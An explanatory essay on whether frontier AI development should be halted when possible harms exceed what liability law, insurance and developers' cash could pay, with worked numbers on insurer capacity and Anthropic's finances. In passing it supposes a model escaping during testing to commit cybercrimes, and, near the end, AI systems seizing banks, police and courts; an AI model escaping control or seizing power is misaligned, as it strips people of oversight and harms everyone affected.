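# Halting Advanced AI Development When Its Harms Exceed What Liability and Insurance Can Cover

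## What liability and insurance do, and the argument for a halt

Liability law makes people and companies pay for the harm they cause, and insurance spreads those payments over many policyholders. Both depend on somebody having the money. Some campaigners and legislators believe that advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose systems now in development, and their successors) could do harm so large or irreversible that nobody could pay for it, and that governments or courts should therefore make companies halt its development. Opponents of a halt include people who share the fear of catastrophe but prefer other remedies, and people who think a halt would do more harm than good.

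Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, to block further development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The five are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. That same week, Anthropic had warned investors in its share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The plaintiffs cite this warning in their complaint, according to Athrappully's (2026) *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*.

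### How liability works

In Filan's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, defines a tort as nearly any civil wrong other than a breach of contract. If the injured person sues and wins, the court orders the defendant to pay. Car crashes, medical malpractice and defective products are the familiar examples. AI companies already face such suits, and Econofact, an economics publication, describes two. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI over the chatbot's design. In the same year, a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its autopilot software and awarded the victims more than $240 million, which a company of Tesla's size can pay.

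Often the plaintiff has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Courts usually keep that inquiry narrow. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, imagines a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. On Weil's reading, an AI developer that ran the standard tests and safety training before release would probably not be liable if a third party bypassed the safeguards and used the model for a huge fraud.

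Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm even if the defendant took reasonable care. Courts apply it to activities they consider abnormally dangerous: uncommon activities that can badly hurt other people even when everyone is careful. Blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger are standard examples. Weil would also apply strict liability to training and deploying frontier AI.

If the plaintiff wins, the court awards compensatory damages, which in theory should leave the victim as well off as if the injury had never happened. The court may add punitive damages to punish or deter. Weil explains to Filan that current US law requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and that the Constitution's due process clause limits how far they may exceed the compensatory damages.

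Liability compensates victims, and the prospect of paying deters carelessness. Deterrence matters because of externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. If a company sells an AI product that injures a bystander, neither the buyer nor the seller has a financial reason to consider the injury unless the law makes one of them pay for it.

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Weil points out that once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, a bigger one costs the company nothing extra. Let *H* be the harm a disaster would do, *A* the most the company could pay, and *p* the chance of the disaster. The public's expected loss is *p* × *H*, but if *H* is larger than *A*, the company's expected bill is only *p* × *A*. Suppose that *H* is $1 trillion,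 *A* is $50 billion, and a safety measure would cut *p* from 2% to 1%. The measure would reduce the public's expected loss by $10 billion but the company's expected bill by only $500 million. If it cost $1 billion, liability alone would give the company no reason to buy it.

### How insurance works, and when it fails

Insurance can raise the sum that victims collect, because an insurer holds premiums from many customers who will never claim. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1% chance of a $300,000 fire in a given year. It should expect about 100 fires and $30 million in claims. If the fires are independent, the standard deviation is about 10 fires, so a year with more than 130 is very rare, and a reserve somewhat above $30 million lets the insurer pay every claim in nearly all years. Covering more houses makes total claims more predictable, because the standard deviation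 as a share of expected claims is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of policies. Reinsurers sell cover to insurers and pool losses in the same way, across many regions and kinds of risk.

Now suppose that a single cause would burn all the houses at once, and that the chance of this is again 1% a year. The expected cost is still $30 million a year. But in a typical century the insurer pays nothing for 99 years and then owes $3 billion at once, equal to a hundred years of premiums at $30 million a year. Insuring more of these houses makes that loss larger. This is a correlated loss, in which one cause produces many claims at once. A reinsurer can absorb it only by holding enough other risks that the same cause does not affect.

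AI could produce losses of this kind, since a flaw in one widely used model would expose all of its customers. In the press report *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, says insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". He also thinks the sector lacks capacity for companies that provide models. Capacity is the most that insurers and reinsurers together are willing and able to pay for one kind of loss.

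Insurers' willingness to cover a risk depends partly on records of past losses, because they set premiums by estimating how often losses happen and how large they are. A new technology has few such records. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature.

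When losses exceed what private insurers can cover, a state can promise to pay the rest, which is called a government backstop. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives nuclear accidents as the established example. Private insurers may cover part of the loss, and the state sometimes acts as reinsurer of last resort above their limit. According to Tran, slow, diffuse damage such as climate change exceeds what insurance and reinsurance markets can absorb, and governments have struggled to agree on an alternative.

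### Ways of stopping

Halts differ in how they end and in who has the power to end them. A pause has an end date or conditions for resuming, while a ban has no planned end and usually covers a defined kind of system. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill in the US Congress from Sanders and Casar, would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and would pause other advanced development until a new federal agency has written rules.

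A company can also choose to stop. After Florida asked a court in September 2026 to restrain OpenAI, a company spokesperson said that OpenAI had already paused training its most capable models and would not resume without additional safeguards (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). OpenAI set that condition itself and decides when it has been met. Its competitors can also carry on, which is why the protesters Campbell (2026) covered in March in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* wanted the heads of several companies to commit publicly to a conditional pause.

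A court can impose a halt through an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. Courts traditionally ask whether money would be an adequate remedy instead. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a study of the lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, recounts an American case from the 1940s in which a coal company was pulling pillars from a mine and a railway feared a landslide onto its track. The trial judge refused to intervene because he thought money could repair the track and a slide was unlikely to hit a passing train. The appeals court reversed him because no payment is an adequate remedy for a death, and declared that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

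Judges can act before a trial by granting a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial ends, sometimes for years. They weigh how likely the plaintiff is to win against how badly the plaintiff needs protection in the meantime, and the stronger the case on one, the less the plaintiff has to show on the other. The collider suits are little evidence of how judges would rule on a danger to everyone on Earth. Some plaintiffs feared that the machine would create a black hole, but none of the suits Johnson studied reached a ruling on the danger itself.

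Several requests for such orders against AI companies are now before American courts. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending when the nonprofits sued in November. The Hindustan Times also reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against developing self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values. The nonprofits' request goes furthest. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute about business practices and asks the court to forbid each company to develop or deploy anything more capable than its best current model, according to Athrappully. Existing products could stay on sale. Phil Aroneanu, executive director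 of the Irreplaceable Education Fund, one of the four plaintiffs, says in Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* that the freeze should last until the technology is under control and the public has "a say and a stake in its future". The freeze would therefore be temporary, though it could last a very long time.

### The argument in five premises

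The lawsuits, the bill and the legal scholarship each supply parts of one argument. In order, it runs:

1. Advanced AI could cause harm beyond any possible payment.
2. Liability would then neither compensate the victims nor fully deter the developers.
3. Imposing such a risk on people who have not agreed to it needs a justification other than the promise to pay.
4. No lesser remedy is sufficient.
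5. A halt would reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.

Therefore a halt is justified.

For a legislator or judge, each premise is a question, and a firm no to any of them defeats this argument for a halt. The first is partly about how much developers, insurers and governments could pay and which harms would exceed that. Harm is uncompensable if no defendant, insurer or fund could pay for it, or if it leaves nobody alive to receive the money. Critics of this premise think the catastrophic scenarios are too speculative to act on. Tran takes those scenarios seriously but grants that technical and policy experts still dispute how likely they are and how they would come about.

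People disagree about whether liability can still deter AI developers when the worst harm cannot be compensated. Those who reject the second premise think the threat of ruin is deterrent enough. Anthropic took roughly that position in a letter that Weil quotes, written to California lawmakers about a 2024 bill. The company preferred "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" to enforcement before any harm. Weil thinks the letter is inadequate on this point because, as he writes in the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible.

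The third premise is the moral claim that a company may not expose people, without their agreement, to harm it could never compensate them for. Insurance data can't settle whether this is right. Aroneanu's demand for a public say assumes it, or at least assumes that a company may not impose such a danger on its own authority. Someone who judges every risky activity by its total expected costs and benefits will reject the premise as it stands, because they give consent no separate weight and see the company's inability to pay as a problem of incentives that policy might correct.

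Weil disagrees with the advocates of a halt about the fourth premise. He wants strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages after a near miss, meaning a harmful event small enough to compensate that shows a much larger one was possible. Other scholars also propose remedies short of a halt, but disagree with him about how central liability should be. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues against Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who would rely mainly on regulators and use tort law as a "gap-filler" until the regulations exist. An essay published by the Institute for Law & AI focuses on insurers instead. Insurers of AI might have reason to demand precautions, much as a company that insures a whole neighbourhood against fire gains from every fireproofed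 house, while each owner considers only the benefit to their own. A decision-maker has to judge whether any of these remedies, alone or combined, would be enough.

The last premise is that a halt would work and that its downsides would be tolerable. Some critics doubt that it would work, because developers could move to another country or because rivals abroad would not stop. Others focus on the downsides. The Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale for fear of harming the country's ability to compete with China, the Hindustan Times reports. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the Sanders and Casar bill as unlikely to pass Congress. A halt would also delay or prevent the benefits of advanced AI, so someone who expects AI to cure major diseases can accept the first four premises and still think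 that stopping would sacrifice too much.

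## How much developers and their insurers could pay

People harmed in an AI accident could collect from the developer's insurance, its cash, whatever it could still borrow or raise by selling shares and, in rare cases, its owners. These sources differ greatly in size, and the accident itself would shrink some of them. Anthropic's ability to pay is the easiest to estimate because the company had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

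### Insurance already held

In 2025 OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relays a Financial Times report. Insurers had refused to sell more comprehensive cover. OpenAI was therefore considering self-insurance, in which a company sets aside its own money for claims. It had roughly $60 billion from investors to draw on. Anthropic was already using its own money to pay part of a $1.5 billion settlement. Self-insurance doesn't increase the total a company can pay, because the money set aside is already counted in the company's cash.

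Policies written specifically for AI are small. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times carried in October 2026 as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says in the same report that the biggest developers would buy, and could afford, billions of dollars of cover, but that this much cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A shortage is good for his business. Nick Studer of the broker Marsh also sees too little capacity, though he thinks that is changing.

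Developers also hold the policies that most technology companies buy, for general liability, cyber incidents and professional errors. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects these to pay for most of the small AI accidents seen so far, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information. (Trout works for a startup that insures AI, though the company did not fund the paper.) He expects them to pay little in a catastrophe, because they almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payout for each error. In Trout's example, a company with a limit of $5 million per claim suffers a data breach and faces 50 lawsuits. The insurer pays at most $5 million for all 50, because they arise from one breach.

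Another mistake is to count policies that exclude AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard wording for much of the US market, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI (National Law Review, *The AI Exclusion Wave*). CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal or advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers products and completed work. A business's $10 million general liability policy would pay nothing for an injury caused by its chatbot's advice if the policy included CG 40 47.

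It is hard to say how much cover these forms have removed so far. Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, according to *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, by the law firm Hunton. But a filing only gives an insurer the option of using an exclusion, and Hunton describes the rollout as limited. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions it had asked to use, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, says many AI losses still fall within traditional policies. Marsh says it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insists on excluding AI.

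Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions AI losses nor excludes them. Trout notes that courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour, so insurers could owe substantial sums under silent cover. But an insurer can add an exclusion when the policy is renewed, so an estimate based on last year's policies may already overstate what insurers could pay.

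Policies that explicitly mention AI also have gaps. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes a cyber policy with a $5 million overall limit that might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Some insurers also exclude AI failures that affect many customers at once, which is the case that matters here. Hunton has seen policies that exclude "black-box" systems whose workings the policyholder can't explain, and Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

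Most of these policies belong to businesses that use AI, and they could help victims who sue the user instead of the developer. But an insurer that pays for a developer's mistake can usually sue the developer to get its money back. When it does, the developer bears the loss, so the policy doesn't add to the total that developers and their insurers can pay.

### What the insurance market could add

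Kevin Kalinich, the Aon executive who warned about correlated AI losses, thinks insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from a single company but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error, according to aicentral. Even at $1 million each, those claims would total $10 billion, at least 20 times the single loss he thinks insurers could absorb.

Trout estimates a much higher limit, about $20 billion, based on the largest liability policies that insurers have ever written, for airlines and nuclear operators. Single policies reach the low billions, and some companies hold several. Kalinich's estimate reflects how insurers see AI now, while Trout's comes from industries with decades of accident records. For AI, $20 billion is a limit that a mature insurance market might one day reach.

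Not all of insurers' capital is available for AI claims, because it also backs every house, car and factory they cover. Trout puts the combined surplus of US property and casualty insurers at around $1.1 trillion, and in a footnote he roughly estimates the total cover they have promised at $30 trillion to $45 trillion. The surplus is therefore only 2% to 4% of what they would owe if every policy paid its maximum.

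Regulators also limit how much an insurer can promise to pay for one event. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence. If an AI accident with a 1% annual chance would bankrupt an insurer, that risk alone would be double what the rules allow. The insurer would have to reduce its coverage, however high a premium the developer offered.

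In the prospectus it made public in October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry might lack the capacity and expertise to cover catastrophic AI incidents. The National Law Review also quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, which would leave it with "potentially significant uninsured losses". Companies have good reason to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, because shareholders can sue over one that was left out. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that long lists are common. The warning also gives no figure for the harm or for the industry's capacity, so it is weak evidence about the size of the gap between them, though it is better evidence that Anthropic doesn't expect insurance to fill that gap.

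### Cash, and who else can claim it

The largest developers have far more cash than insurance. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to the blogger thezvi's reading of the prospectus. Its November share sale raised $81.3 billion. Part of that went to founders selling some of their own shares, and the company expected to receive about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A private sale of shares to Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and others raised $26 billion more. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) puts the resulting cash at about $230 billion, which is 460 times the upper end of Kalinich's insurance estimate for a single company.

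Anthropic has other plans for this money. It has committed about $895.4 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, of which about $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). It also made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). Goldman Sachs analysts don't expect it to have a year of positive free cash flow until 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

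If Anthropic went bankrupt, its suppliers would compete with the victims for its remaining money. US bankruptcy law generally pays lenders that hold collateral first. Accident victims and unpaid suppliers then usually rank equally, and each receives the same fraction of its claim. About $450 billion of Anthropic's commitments are cloud computing contracts, most of them impossible to cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. If courts awarded victims $1 trillion, the cloud companies claimed their full $450 billion, and $230 billion remained to pay both groups, each would receive about 16% of its claim, or about $159 billion for the victims. This probably overstates the suppliers' share, because they could reduce their claims by renting the computers to someone else.

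Other developers' resources vary widely. In mid-2025, Trout found that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought a sudden liability of $20 billion could plausibly bankrupt smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere. He was unsure whether it would bankrupt Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $60 billion. Less than a year and a half later, Anthropic had more than $220 billion in cash alone, so an estimate of an AI developer's ability to pay is of little use without a date.

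### What a trillion-dollar market value is worth to victims

According to The Irish Times, Anthropic's shares closed at about $97 on November 19, their first day of trading, valuing the company at $1.3 trillion. Mint reports a value of nearly $1.8 trillion. The higher figures generally include stock options and restricted shares that employees could later turn into ordinary shares.

Market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares. The company doesn't hold that money, but if its prospects are valuable, it can raise some of it by selling new shares or borrowing. Suppose that Anthropic owed victims $1 trillion but the accident did no other damage to its business. It could pay them in full by using its $230 billion in cash and selling $770 billion of new shares. With its cash gone, the company would be worth about $1.07 trillion, of which the new investors would own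 72% and the old shareholders 28%. This would be by far the largest share sale in history, about seven times what Anthropic raised in November from its public and private sales combined.

Now suppose the accident also destroys the business. Customers leave, regulators order the models offline, and nothing of value remains except the cash. Nobody would buy new shares in a company that had $230 billion and owed $1 trillion, because the money would go straight to the victims. An accident large enough to produce trillion-dollar claims seems much more likely to end this way than to leave the business unharmed. Trout uses nuclear power as a precedent. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, the public and regulators turned against the whole industry, and Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout thought Anthropic might be able to raise money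 to pay a large liability, but only if the accident didn't scare off its investors. Its investors include Google, Amazon and Nvidia, whose own shares would probably fall too.

Market values also swing widely without any accident. On the first day of trading, Anthropic's shares fell from a high of $115 to close at $97.17, cutting the company's market value by roughly $240 billion within hours. That was slightly more than all the cash it held. The Nasdaq index had already lost more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

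Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi, and the stock market listing should make it easier for the company to borrow more. After a disaster, though, lenders would be as wary as shareholders. Anthropic would still have any unspent cash it had borrowed beforehand, but it would also owe that money, so an estimate of what it could pay is too high if it counts the cash without subtracting the debt.

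Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. Courts occasionally make exceptions, typically when an owner has used a company as a front. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%, stakes worth roughly $195 billion and $170 billion at the close of the first day of trading. If Anthropic failed, both companies could lose those sums, but victims would have no claim on either company's other assets unless they could show that it had itself done something wrong. The founders would also normally keep the roughly $2 billion they received for their shares in November. Trout counts Elon Musk's fortune, then about $374 billion, as a reason to think his AI company could pay a large claim. Musk could choose to put more money in, but limited liability means he wouldn't have to.

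For Anthropic in late November 2026, the layers add up roughly as follows.

| Source of money | If the business survives intact | If the business collapses |
|---|---|---|
| AI insurance | At most about $0.5 billion | At most about $0.5 billion |
| Cash | $230 billion | $230 billion, shared with other creditors |
| New shares and loans | Up to $1.07 trillion in principle | Almost nothing |
| Shareholders' other assets | Nothing | Nothing |
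| Most that victims could collect | About $1.3 trillion | About $160 billion to $230 billion |

The insurance figure assumes that Anthropic's coverage equals the most Kalinich thinks insurers could lose on one company. That may be too high, but it makes almost no difference to either total.

### The judgment-proof problem in numbers

In his 1986 paper *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell analysed how a limited ability to pay weakens deterrence. His reasoning can be used to work out how much a developer must have at stake before it will buy a given precaution.

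Suppose a precaution costs $3 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion accident from 2% to 1%. It reduces society's expected loss by $10 billion, so it is worth taking. But a company with only $200 billion to lose would see its own expected loss fall from $4 billion to $2 billion. It would be spending $3 billion to save $2 billion, so it would decline.

The same company would break even if it had $300 billion to lose, which is the price of the precaution divided by the reduction in probability ($3 billion ÷ 0.01). If it had more to lose, it would buy the precaution. A company with $200 billion to lose would refuse any precaution of this kind priced between $2 billion and $10 billion, even though society would gain from every one.

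The problem is worse for precautions that limit the damage without making the accident less likely. Suppose better containment would reduce the harm from $1 trillion to $400 billion but leave the chance of an accident at 2%. Expected harm would fall by $12 billion, but the company with $200 billion would save nothing, because either accident would take everything it had.

However, a company that may go bankrupt gets its safety precautions at a small discount, because its victims can't later collect the money it spent on them. Trout credits this point to the economist Randolph Beard and, following Shavell, adds that it matters little when accidents are unlikely. In the example, the discount is 1% of $3 billion, or $30 million, which lowers the threshold from $300 billion to $297 billion.

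The liability rule matters much more. The calculation so far assumes strict liability, but under negligence, a company that took reasonable care would owe nothing. If courts regarded the $3 billion precaution as part of reasonable care, buying it would spare a company an expected bill of 2% of its assets. The threshold for buying it would fall to $150 billion in assets, so the company with $200 billion would buy it. But if judges keep to the narrow inquiry that Weil describes, they may never ask about an expensive and novel safety measure, and negligence would then give the developer no reason to pay for it.

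There is some evidence that companies behave as Shavell's model predicts. Trout cites studies of environmental liability, by Ringleb and Wiggins and by Boomhower, as strong evidence. A company in this position also has little reason to buy insurance against losses it would never have to pay, which is the usual argument for compulsory insurance.

### Reputation, survival and managers' motives

Many people find this model too simple, because a company's owners would lose its expected future profits as well as its current assets. In Anthropic's case, the stock market valued the cash and those profits together at $1.3 trillion. If an accident would destroy all of that, cutting its chance by one percentage point is worth $13 billion to the shareholders, so they should be willing to pay $3 billion for it. The collapse in market value that leaves the victims unpaid also punishes the owners. Someone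 can therefore accept that a developer could never pay for a catastrophe and still think it has a strong reason to prevent one.

Trout takes this reply seriously but finds that a company's wish to survive can make it less safe as well as safer. He draws on a 2017 model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company can fail because of an accident or because of poor profits. A company that worries mainly about an accident may take more care than society needs. But one that worries mainly about poor profits spends less on safety than Shavell's model alone predicts, because every dollar spent on precautions makes that kind of failure more likely. Trout thinks many AI startups worry mainly about profits, since their investors expect rapid growth and may abandon a company that falls behind.

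With the same numbers, a small added risk of falling behind competitors would reverse the decision. Suppose that the $3 billion precaution also delays the developer's next model, and that a developer that fell behind would lose the whole $1.3 trillion. The precaution is worth $13 billion to shareholders and costs them $3 billion, for a net gain of $10 billion. If the delay raises the chance of falling behind by more than about 0.8 percentage points, the expected loss exceeds that gain, and a developer that wants to survive has a reason to skip the precaution.

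Trout was writing about companies that were burning through their investors' money in 2025. Anthropic now has $230 billion in the bank and is no longer close to running out, so that part of his argument is weaker. But the fear of falling behind remains. As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic's plan centers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

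A developer's concern for its reputation protects customers better than bystanders. A developer whose product deletes its customers' files will lose those customers, so it has reason to fix the problem regardless of the law. Trout finds less commercial pressure to prevent rare accidents that mostly hurt other people, such as a model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes. If one developer caused a disaster, the public would probably turn against all of them, so a careless company would bear only part of the reputational damage it caused.

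Nuclear plant owners, for example, already had liability insurance and a great deal to lose before the Three Mile Island accident, yet they set up a serious system for inspecting one another only afterward. Their shared reputation also gave them a reason to keep damaging information quiet. When Three Mile Island's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging details about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

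Managers' personal motives are harder to test. Trout cites research suggesting that executives neglect rare disasters because they hold their jobs for only a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter. This fits Anthropic poorly because its seven founders control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, so outside investors can't easily force them to hurry. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe. But thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, and that most of Amodei's proposals depend on the rest of the industry joining in.

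Founders who control their company can be patient, but nobody can easily overrule them if they are wrong about the risk. Trout thinks young industries attract overconfident people, and that even well-meaning developers become more dangerous as their number grows, because only one of them has to misjudge a system and release it.

Trout concludes that competition, overconfidence and shared reputation distort developers' decisions more than the inability to pay does. He argues partly from intuition, asking whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He expects most readers to say no. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but researchers' preferences are weak evidence of how companies respond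 to liability.

Trout's conclusion also depends on the size of accident he chose. He asked whether developers could pay $20 billion because that was roughly the most that insurers could cover, and the largest developers clearly could. But even a company with several hundred billion dollars in net assets would fall far short of paying a $1 trillion claim. The pressures that he and Shavell describe would still apply in that case.

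## Which harms would go past that amount

Victims of an AI disaster could go unpaid for four reasons. The total damages could exceed the money available. A single fault could produce so many claims at once that insurers refuse to cover it. The money could exist, but victims could have no legal way to get it. Or the loss could be permanent, as with human extinction, which would leave nobody to pay.

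If insurers refuse to cover a fault, or courts refuse to hear a claim, a government could in principle change the rules or pay the victims itself, so the harm isn't strictly uncompensable. Anyone who argues for a halt on the grounds of uncompensable harm therefore has to show that AI could cause losses that are permanent or too large for any fund to cover.

### Losses larger than all the money available

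Suppose someone uses an AI model to design a virus that kills a million people. One way to price the deaths is the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts it at $14.2 million. The figure is based on what people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of death. If a million people would each pay $14.20 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average.

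A million deaths at this value come to $14.2 trillion, about 11 times the combined surplus (assets minus what they owe) of US property and casualty insurers. That surplus was $1.30 trillion in mid-2026, according to Verisk's *U.S. PC insurers post strong underwriting gains through first half of 2026* (2026). State regulators counted $1.27 trillion six months earlier, in NAIC's *2025 annual property and casualty and title insurance industries analysis report* (2026). If insurers paid out their whole surplus, families would receive $1.3 million per death, or 9% of the official value. Anthropic's $230 billion in cash would cover about 16,000 deaths.

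Courts, however, usually base awards for a death on losses such as income and companionship rather than on this value, and the awards are often far lower. At $1 million per death, a million deaths would cost $1 trillion, which is less than insurers' surplus but more than four times Anthropic's cash. Whether a million deaths would exceed insurers' money therefore depends on the amount assigned to each death.

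The US government could pay far more than insurers. It spends roughly $7 trillion a year, so the $14.2 trillion bill for a million deaths is about two years of federal spending, which it could borrow and repay over decades. Private companies probably couldn't pay that much, but a rich country might. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that governments already bear some of this risk because they can't credibly refuse to help after a major disaster. If a disaster killed a tenth of humanity, over 800 million people, the bill at the same value per death would be more than $11 quadrillion. No government could pay that, since it is roughly a hundred times what the world produces in a year.

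### Many claims from one fault

Hunton gives the example of an AI-enabled cyberattack that spreads through a shared vendor. If one such attack shut down 10,000 businesses and each lost $5 million, the total would be $50 billion. Insurers fear this kind of correlated loss, but Anthropic has more than four times that amount in cash. If Anthropic were liable, and the attack hadn't ruined the company, it could pay every business in full.

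One fault can also cause several kinds of damage, and a policy may cover only some of them. Cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury and physical damage, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, which relays a CNBC report. If a faulty model ran both a hospital's records and its equipment, the hospital's cyber insurer might pay for the lost data but not for the injured patients.

Jaymin Kim of Marsh argues in the same report that AI is not a separate category of risk, because it causes harms that insurers already know. That is a good reason to expect existing kinds of policy to cover many AI accidents eventually, but it doesn't solve the problem of correlated losses.

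### Losses that victims cannot recover in law

Alissa Lugo, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, estimates that the number of deaths worldwide in which AI played some part could pass 2,000 by the end of 2026, Digi24 reports. Even at $14.2 million each, those deaths would come to about $28 billion, which the largest developers could pay. But to win in court, a family generally has to prove more than that AI played some part. They have to show that the person would probably have lived if the AI system had worked properly. Tran thinks claimants are at a disadvantage in proving this because AI systems are opaque and many companies may have helped to build one product.

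National borders make it even harder to recover damages. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal, but the claim never went ahead. Tran uses the case to show that even one person's injury can raise hard questions about which country's courts and laws apply. OpenAI could easily have afforded the damages, so even a small harm can be unrecoverable. In another of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a free American model, and the chatbot gives bad advice. Patients can sue the local company, but if it is insolvent they may get nothing, because the law on the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

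Some losses are hard to recover even within one country. Courts in the United States and elsewhere generally reject negligence claims from strangers who lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. If an AI system shut down a port for a month, lorry drivers and shops that lost income would probably have no claim. Diffuse harm is even harder to claim for. Widespread false information might weaken trust in elections, but no voter could show how much money they had lost. If a foreign government used AI to attack a power grid, state immunity would usually prevent the victims from suing that government in their own country's courts.

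Tran follows Louis Pauly in sorting risks by how complex they are and how long the response takes. Private insurers do best with simple harms that need a quick response, because they can identify the victims and count the losses. Much of the harm in this group is slow and complex, and a larger fund would do little good if nobody could say whom it should pay.

### Permanent losses

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes: human extinction, the permanent loss of civilisation, and irreversible disempowerment, in which people survive but can't regain control of their future. A severe catastrophe would not necessarily lead to any of them, because people might recover from it.

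Extinction would leave no victims to compensate and no courts to order payment. Trout calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem" and adds that governments would be judgment-proof too, so a government backstop would be worthless.

Disempowerment is different because it would leave billions of potential claimants. But if AI systems had taken control of the banks, the police and the courts, nobody could enforce a judge's ruling against them. Disempowerment could also develop without any acute catastrophe, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, so there might never be a moment when people realised they should sue.

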